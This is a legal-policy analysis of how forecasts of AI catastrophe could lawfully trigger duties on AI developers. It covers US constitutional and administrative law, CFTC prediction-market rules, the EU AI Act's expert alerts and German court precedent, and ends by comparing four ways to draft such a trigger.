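Congress can't let its own forecasters decide when a duty on AI developers takes effect. The 1985 budget law had the Comptroller General judge the projected deficit and tell the president how much to cut. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court ruled that this meant carrying out the law, which Congress can't assign to an official whose removal it can initiate. The Congressional Budget Office could therefore advise on an AI forecast but couldn't issue one that binds developers. Congress also couldn't let one of its houses cancel the trigger by a vote, because a 1983 ruling on such vetoes requires it to pass a new law.

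The Constitution's Appointments Clause adds another condition. Anyone who holds a continuing federal position with significant legal authority is an "officer". The president must appoint senior officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress can let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, whom someone more senior supervises.

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) shows how this works for a panel of experts. US health insurers must cover certain preventive services free of charge if a task force of 16 volunteer experts gives them a grade of A or B. Some employers objected, including to covering drugs that prevent HIV. Both sides accepted that the experts were officers. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they were inferior officers, because the health secretary could remove them at any time and could block a grade before it took effect. The secretary's appointments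 of them were therefore valid.

An expert panel's rating can already start a duty for private companies in the United States. That panel judges medical evidence rather than forecasting disaster, but an AI panel would need the same legal structure. A rating can also take effect without any action by the secretary, so inaction is less of an obstacle. This was acceptable for properly appointed officers under supervision, but might not be for a private panel.

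Giving the secretary this control makes the panel less independent. The law creating the task force requires it to be free of political pressure as far as practicable, but the Court found this compatible with the secretary's power to fire its members. The record of budget forecasts suggests that forecasters do better when they don't answer to a politician. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the secretary to publish the panel's original number alongside any reason for rejecting it. Putting the trigger in an ordinary government department would also be prudent, because Justice Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that giving such powers to agencies outside the president's direct control raises "substantial questions".

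Abaluck's evaluator models can't be officers, since nobody can appoint a computer program or hold it to account. An official would presumably have to adopt a model's forecast before it could bind anyone. This inference rests on the rules for people, because no court has heard such a case.

### What an agency could do by rule

An agency could adopt a forecast trigger without new legislation only if an existing law authorised it. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges have decided for themselves what the law means. Under the "major questions" doctrine, they also expect clear authority for measures of great economic and political importance. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that these two changes explain why the Supreme Court felt able to leave the generous intelligible-principle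 test alone. No federal law clearly lets an agency pause AI development, so a pause adopted this way would almost certainly fail. A reporting duty has better prospects because the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden's 2023 order based its reporting threshold on that Act.

Even an agency with legal authority normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain its choice rationally. Courts are fairly tolerant of agencies' predictions. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted a nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently buried waste would release nothing, and told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An AI agency could use the cost-loss rule to explain its threshold, but it would find it harder to explain why it trusted one group of forecasters over another whose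 estimate was thirty times lower.

Appeals courts also expect agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a rule so that people can criticise those studies. This conflicts with Abaluck's plan to seal the evaluators' explanations, which would contain trade secrets and possibly dangerous biological information. An agency could publish the method, the exact questions and the evaluators' track record, and let a judge see the rest in private, but it is uncertain whether that would satisfy a court.

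Once a rule with a formula is in force, the agency doesn't have to repeat the whole rulemaking process whenever the number changes. The FCC, for example, sets its new percentage every quarter with a short public notice. The Constitution doesn't entitle anyone to an individual hearing on a rule that applies generally, but officials who act against a few people on facts specific to them must give those people a chance to respond. Abaluck's example question concerns one company's model, so officials who based a pause on it would have to give that company a chance to respond.

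The government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required inspectors to stop surface mining immediately if they found an imminent danger. The Court allowed this because the mine's owner could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. An AI law could use the same procedure. But an AI official would be acting on a forecast rather than a hazard seen on site, and a lab would argue that a 10% chance of harm within a year is not an imminent danger.

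The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 also applies to panels that an agency sets up to advise it. Such a panel needs a charter, balanced membership, public records and generally open meetings, with at least 15 days' notice. The head of the agency can close a meeting to protect secrets. The panel may only give advice unless Congress or the president specifically provides otherwise, so an agency couldn't make the panel's median forecast binding without further authority.

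An agency might avoid the Act in two ways. The Act doesn't cover people who each give an individual opinion, so the agency might collect separate forecasts and calculate the median itself. An opponent would reply that the median is still the group's opinion. The agency might also hire a contractor to choose and run the panel, since an appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Act did not cover a panel run this way for the Environmental Protection Agency. Either method would save time but reduce the openness that might make people trust the forecast.

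### Whether an exchange could list the contracts

A trigger based on a prediction market can work only if the market is legal. US exchanges such as Kalshi are overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else). The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that an exchange can list a new contract without prior approval by certifying that it follows the rules. Exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025.

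The CFTC can ban a contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, an unlawful activity or a similar activity that the agency has named by rule. In 2023 the CFTC banned Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress, arguing that betting on elections is itself gaming. A court overturned the ban in 2024, ruling that a contract "involves" an activity only if that activity is the contract's subject, which in this case was elections.

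In June 2026 the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed to adopt the court's reading and set out how the agency would judge the public interest. According to the Congressional Research Service, the proposal treats contracts on terrorism, assassination and war as "highly likely" to fail, and those on crime as likely to, unless they concern general crime rates over a long period. Applying those tests to AI gives something like this:

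| Contract | Banned category | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a virology test by June | None | Good |
| AI helps someone carry out a biological attack | Terrorism or crime | Very poor |
| National losses from AI-assisted fraud exceed a set sum this year | Crime, but at a general rate | Fair |
| An AI system causes a deadly accident with no attacker | Probably none | Uncertain |
| The government imposes the AI duty | None | Good |

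An exchange is least likely to be able to list the contract closest to Abaluck's worked example. Bond and colleagues' solution to the feedback problem requires a contract on whether the duty will start, and that contract looks acceptable. The CFTC mentioned contracts on regulatory decisions as a way for businesses to insure themselves.

The final rule followed on 4 December 2026. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule keeps the two-step test, under which the CFTC first decides whether a contract involves a listed activity and then whether it is against the public interest. The CFTC must start any review within ten days of the contract's listing and has up to 90 days to finish. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication. A law that relied on a market price would need a substitute in case the contract disappeared, or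 Congress could authorise the contract in the same law.

A contract outside the banned categories can still face legal obstacles. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* quotes the statutory definition, under which the underlying event must have an economic consequence and be beyond the control of the parties to the contract. Any serious AI disaster would have an economic consequence. But a lab controls when it releases a model, so an exchange might have to bar the lab from trading contracts about the release date. Exchanges also cannot list contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, and the law firm Katten notes that CFTC staff issued an advisory on this before the 2026 proposal. Tying a multibillion-dollar duty to a contract would increase the incentive to manipulate it, so a contract that was lawful on its own might become legally doubtful if used as a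 trigger.

Another new rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier for a regulator to see whether a lab caused a sudden fall in the price.

State governments dispute the CFTC's authority over these markets. Many regard sports contracts, which make up more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, as gambling that they may regulate. The CFTC claims exclusive power over event contracts on the exchanges it regulates, and cites a 2026 appeals court ruling in Kalshi's case against New Jersey officials. In October, ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026) reported that states, the National Football League and others were urging the Supreme Court to review the question. If the states won, the effect on AI contracts would depend on the court's reasoning. A ruling that football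 scores lack the required economic consequence would not affect AI contracts, but a ruling that states may regulate event contracts generally could keep traders in some states out of an AI market and reduce trading in it.

Political opposition could close such a market faster than a court could. In 2003 the US Defense Department cancelled a planned market on political instability in the Middle East, one day after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. An expert panel or a set of evaluator models doesn't need an exchange, so it avoids both CFTC oversight and this kind of publicity.

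### Europe's expert alerts

The EU's AI Act already contains most of the parts of a trigger, although none is a forecast. Under Article 51, a model that passes the 10^25 compute threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", the condition for systemic risk. The provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. If the provider disputes that its model poses a systemic risk, the Commission decides.

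The Commission can also classify a smaller model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, its autonomy and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. All of these can be counted or tested now. The Commission may update the thresholds and add indicators as technology changes. But a forecast of catastrophe isn't a measure of capability, so adding one would probably take new legislation.

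The closest thing to an expert trigger is the "qualified alert" in Article 90 of the EU AI Act. A scientific panel of independent experts can send one to the Commission's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons in writing. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and require the provider to reduce the risk. In serious cases, it can have the model withdrawn from the market.

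An alert doesn't have to include a probability, and it doesn't impose a duty on the developer by itself. This makes it slower than a forecast trigger but easier to defend, because a company can contest the reasons for the alert and later the Commission's decision. The panel can also report something nobody thought to write a forecasting question about. The main weakness is that the Commission "may" act on an alert, so it can also do nothing.

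Making the panel's view binding would test a limit on delegation from *Meroni*, a 1958 case about private-law bodies that ran a scrap metal levy. The Court of Justice ruled that an EU institution can delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not wide discretion to make policy. The court relaxed this limit somewhat in 2014, when it upheld the power of the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling (betting that prices will fall) in emergencies, because the law set detailed conditions and required the agency to consult others first.

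The case law doesn't settle whether *Meroni* allows a binding panel. Supporters would say the panel has a narrow technical task because it answers one fixed question, while opponents would say that estimating the risk of an unprecedented disaster takes the wide judgment that *Meroni* forbids delegating. The usual solution is for the Commission to endorse the decision and take legal responsibility for it, much as the FCC does with its projections.

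The EU has also considered letting duties start on a condition. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until some months after it had confirmed that technical standards were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both favoured fixed dates, which are more predictable for companies. If lawmakers found waiting for standards too uncertain, they may be even less willing to accept a forecast as the trigger.

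### The German court and automatic thresholds

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has examined an automatic trigger more closely than any US court. In November 2021 it upheld the contact limits and night-time curfews of the federal emergency brake. It acknowledged that these seriously restricted freedom, and that people lost some legal protection because the law applied directly, with no official order to challenge in the ordinary way. But it held that parliament could choose this form without usurping the executive's role.

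The court gave parliament wide discretion in judging an uncertain danger. Where science has no clear answer, judges check only whether lawmakers had a reasonable factual basis at the time. The court accepted the seven-day incidence as an early sign of pressure on hospitals. The automatic link between incidence and restrictions also counted in the law's favour, because restrictions applied only in districts above the threshold and ended when infections fell. The measure was due to expire after about ten weeks. In a companion decision on school closures, the court indicated that lawmakers who keep such restrictions for longer must try to improve the evidence for them.

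The ruling gives a forecast trigger less support than it first seems to. The judges deferred to parliament's own prediction that an incidence of 100 would lead to trouble. Parliament made that prediction once, in public, and the daily trigger was a count. With a forecast trigger, somebody outside parliament would make a new prediction each time, and the court has not considered whether it would defer to those predictions too. Under the court's reasoning, a pause that covers only the labs in question, ends automatically and expires unless parliament renews it would be easier to justify than an open-ended one.

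### Four ways to write the trigger

Nobody seems to have published a bill that starts an AI duty on a forecast. The most useful model text comes from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose "automatability triggers", under which a duty starts only once AI tools can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a bill against the unauthorised export of models that make it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. Its duties would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool existed that:

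- could tell whether the law covered a model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each;
- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per test;
- produced a summary that people could easily check.

All the numbers are placeholders for lawmakers to change. This is an indicator trigger because it depends on what tools can do today. It is meant to avoid regulating too early, but O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that it could also start a duty too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools do. A drafter could keep the structure and replace the conditions, for example with a determination that the panel's median forecast had been above 10% for 14 days. An official would still make the finding, as in *Field v. Clark*, and a court could review it.

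That wording sets no deadline for the official, which leaves room for delay. A law could handle the official's role in four ways:

| Design | When the forecast passes 10% | Legal risk in the US | Time until the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic duty | The duty starts with no official decision | High with a market or private panel | Days |
| Presumption | The duty starts after 30 days unless an official publishes reasons to stop it | Moderate; lower with an appointed panel | 30 days |
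| Duty to decide | An official must impose or reject the duty within 30 days | Low | 30 days if the official acts on time |
| Advice only | An official receives the forecast and may ignore it | Very low | No set time |

The automatic duty is only the fastest if it survives in court. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a judge has a 50% chance of suspending it for a year, and only a 10% chance of suspending the presumption. The average delays are then:

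Automatic duty: 0.5 × 365 = about 183 days
Presumption: 30 + 0.1 × 365 = about 67 days

Companies have less reason to sue over a reporting duty, and judges have less reason to intervene, so letting a forecast trigger one automatically may be worth the risk. It would be safer if a government department published the forecast, as the Bureau of Reclamation does for Lake Mead's water level.

A duty to decide has the firmest legal basis because an official makes every binding choice. If an agency misses a deadline, US courts can order it to take a specific action that the law requires. But they usually can't dictate its decision, and a lawsuit over the delay could easily last longer than the danger. Advice would be lawful almost anywhere, but Medicare's funding warnings show how little it can achieve.

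For a pause, the presumption seems the best compromise. The 30 days would give labs time to respond, which helps meet the fair-hearing requirement, and an official who wanted to stop the pause would have to defend that choice publicly. The law should have a department head appoint the panel and let them block its forecast, because the Supreme Court accepted that arrangement for the health task force. With a private panel, it would be safer to require an official's signature than to let the pause take effect when no official objects.

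Congress can also include a fallback in case a court strikes down part of a law. The 1985 budget law had one for its automatic cuts, which took over after *Bowsher* and sent the cuts back to Congress for a vote. An AI law could have a stronger fallback. If a court struck down an automatic duty or a presumption, the law could replace it with a duty to decide, so that a forecast above the threshold would still force someone to act.
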